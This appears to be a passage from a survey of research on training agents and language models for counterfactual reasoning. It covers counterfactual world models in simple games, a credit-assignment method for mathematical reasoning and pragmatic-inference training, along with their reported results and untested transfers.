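A counterfactual question may be easier than an ordinary prediction because the factual case contains useful information. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, used this idea to train agents in simple games. Their work does not involve language models.

Agents often learn with the help of a *world model*, a program that predicts the result of an action. An ordinary world model uses only the current situation and the action. A *counterfactual world model* also uses the observed result of one action to predict how the result would have differed under another action if all random factors had stayed the same.

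Suppose a farmer's harvest is twice the amount of fertiliser plus a weather effect, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. The farmer uses 3 units of fertiliser and harvests 812. With 5 units, the harvest would have been 816. To work this out, a model needs to know only that each unit adds 2. Without the observed harvest, it would also have to learn how the weather varies, and its best prediction for 5 units would be the average harvest, 510.5.

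Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that the correct counterfactual model is one of |Ω| candidates, and that the training data contains N pairs of outcomes, each pair produced by different actions but the same luck. The expected error of the best-fitting candidate is then at most

(1 + log |Ω|) / N.

This limit does not depend on how complicated the luck is. An ordinary world model must also learn the distribution of the luck, so its worst-case error is at least the error of estimating that distribution. The counterfactual model therefore has the advantage when luck can take many values or affects the outcome much more than the action does.

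The advantage can disappear when the effect of an action depends heavily on luck, for instance if fertiliser doubles the harvest in some weather and ruins it in others. Then knowing the harvest with 3 units may not make it much easier to predict the harvest with 5. The observed harvest also helps little if the weather hardly varies.

#### Learning from the comparison

An agent can use these predictions to judge its actions by comparing each action's result with what other actions would have produced under the same luck. An action then gets little credit for a good result that came from luck. In a simple guessing task, this method learned faster than standard ones as the random noise increased, and the counterfactual world model became easier to learn than the ordinary one.

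The researchers also tried Chrome's dinosaur game, in which a running dinosaur must jump over or duck under obstacles. They had no pairs of outcomes with the same luck, so they trained an ordinary image-generating world model and used it to infer the random noise that would have produced the observed picture, which is the abduction step applied to images. They then used that noise to generate a picture for a different action. The obstacles in these pictures were much closer to the observed ones, with an error of 2.34 compared with 9.57 for the ordinary world model.

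Agents trained with the counterfactual world model later hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with the ordinary one. Results in the second group varied widely between the 15 training runs, so a few very bad runs may account for much of the difference.

Better play does not show that the predictions about individual cases were right. Kim and colleagues prove that their method remains unbiased with any structural causal model that gives the right probabilities for each action, even if that model does not describe the real environment. An agent could therefore learn equally well from the inert-drug model or the double-edged-drug model, although the two disagree about individual patients.

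### Other uses of "counterfactual" in training

Some training methods have "counterfactual" in their names but do not teach models to answer counterfactual questions. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a way of deciding which steps of a model's reasoning deserve credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound solution, and gives no reward for good reasoning that ends in a small mistake.

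GC²PO divides the reasoning into steps and adds small random changes to the model's hidden state at the end of each step. It gives a step more credit if the probabilities of the possible answers stay about the same and the hidden state does not lose strength. It adds this credit to the usual reward for a correct final answer. Across six sets of mathematics problems, the average score of a model with 7 billion weights rose from 68.6% to 71.8%, compared with 69.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

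The random changes test how stable the model's answer is, but they give the model no past case or changed condition to reason about. A stable step can also be wrong, because a model may make the same mistake despite the changes. Wang and colleagues tested GC²PO on mathematics, code, common sense and logic, so their results do not show whether it improves counterfactual reasoning.

*PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reason about what a speaker could have said instead, but the aim is to understand what the speaker implies. If someone says that some of the guests have arrived, a listener may reason that the speaker would have said "all" if everyone had come. The models wrote their own practice questions and solutions that compared the speaker's words with such alternatives, then trained on them.

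Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on PragMega, a test of implied meaning, from 73.4% to 80.5%. The same training without the comparison of alternatives raised it to 77.5%, so more than half of the gain came from practising on questions about implied meaning. The remaining 3 points are about the size of the test's statistical error, though the comparison also helped on other tests. Park and colleagues found little loss in general knowledge or mathematics but did not test whether the training helped with questions about changed conditions.

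### Transfers that nobody has tested

The clearest successes came from training on short programs, which transferred to other programs, word problems and full English descriptions of a system. In all of these, the prompt provides most or all of the causal rules. None of these training studies tested its models on stories like those in CoBe, where the reader has to work out the rules. One could test a model on CoBe before and after reinforcement learning on programs, to see whether it became less likely to change facts that should stay the same, such as the broken femur. If it did, the training would have taught the model which facts to keep, as well as how to calculate with given rules.

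The studies also leave out questions like the one about Paris and the Eiffel Tower, which require the model to override one stored fact while using another. Questions with meaningless variable names don't require this, because the model has no stored facts about the variables. The researchers did not compare the trained models' answers with measured outcomes. Gui and Toubia made that comparison for their fine-tuned model, but only for how people respond to prices in general, not for what a particular shopper would have done.

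Another limitation is that the language models that learned to answer counterfactual questions in these experiments had at most 7 billion weights, and most began with very low scores. A leading model that can already infer a hidden value may gain little from more practice on small programs.

None of these studies applies the method of *Look Back* to language models either. Programs would be an easy place to try it, since a computer can run the same code twice with the same hidden value and different inputs. A language model could learn to predict the second result with and without seeing the first. No such pair of results exists for a patient who died on drug A, so any skill learned this way would have to transfer to cases that cannot be rerun.
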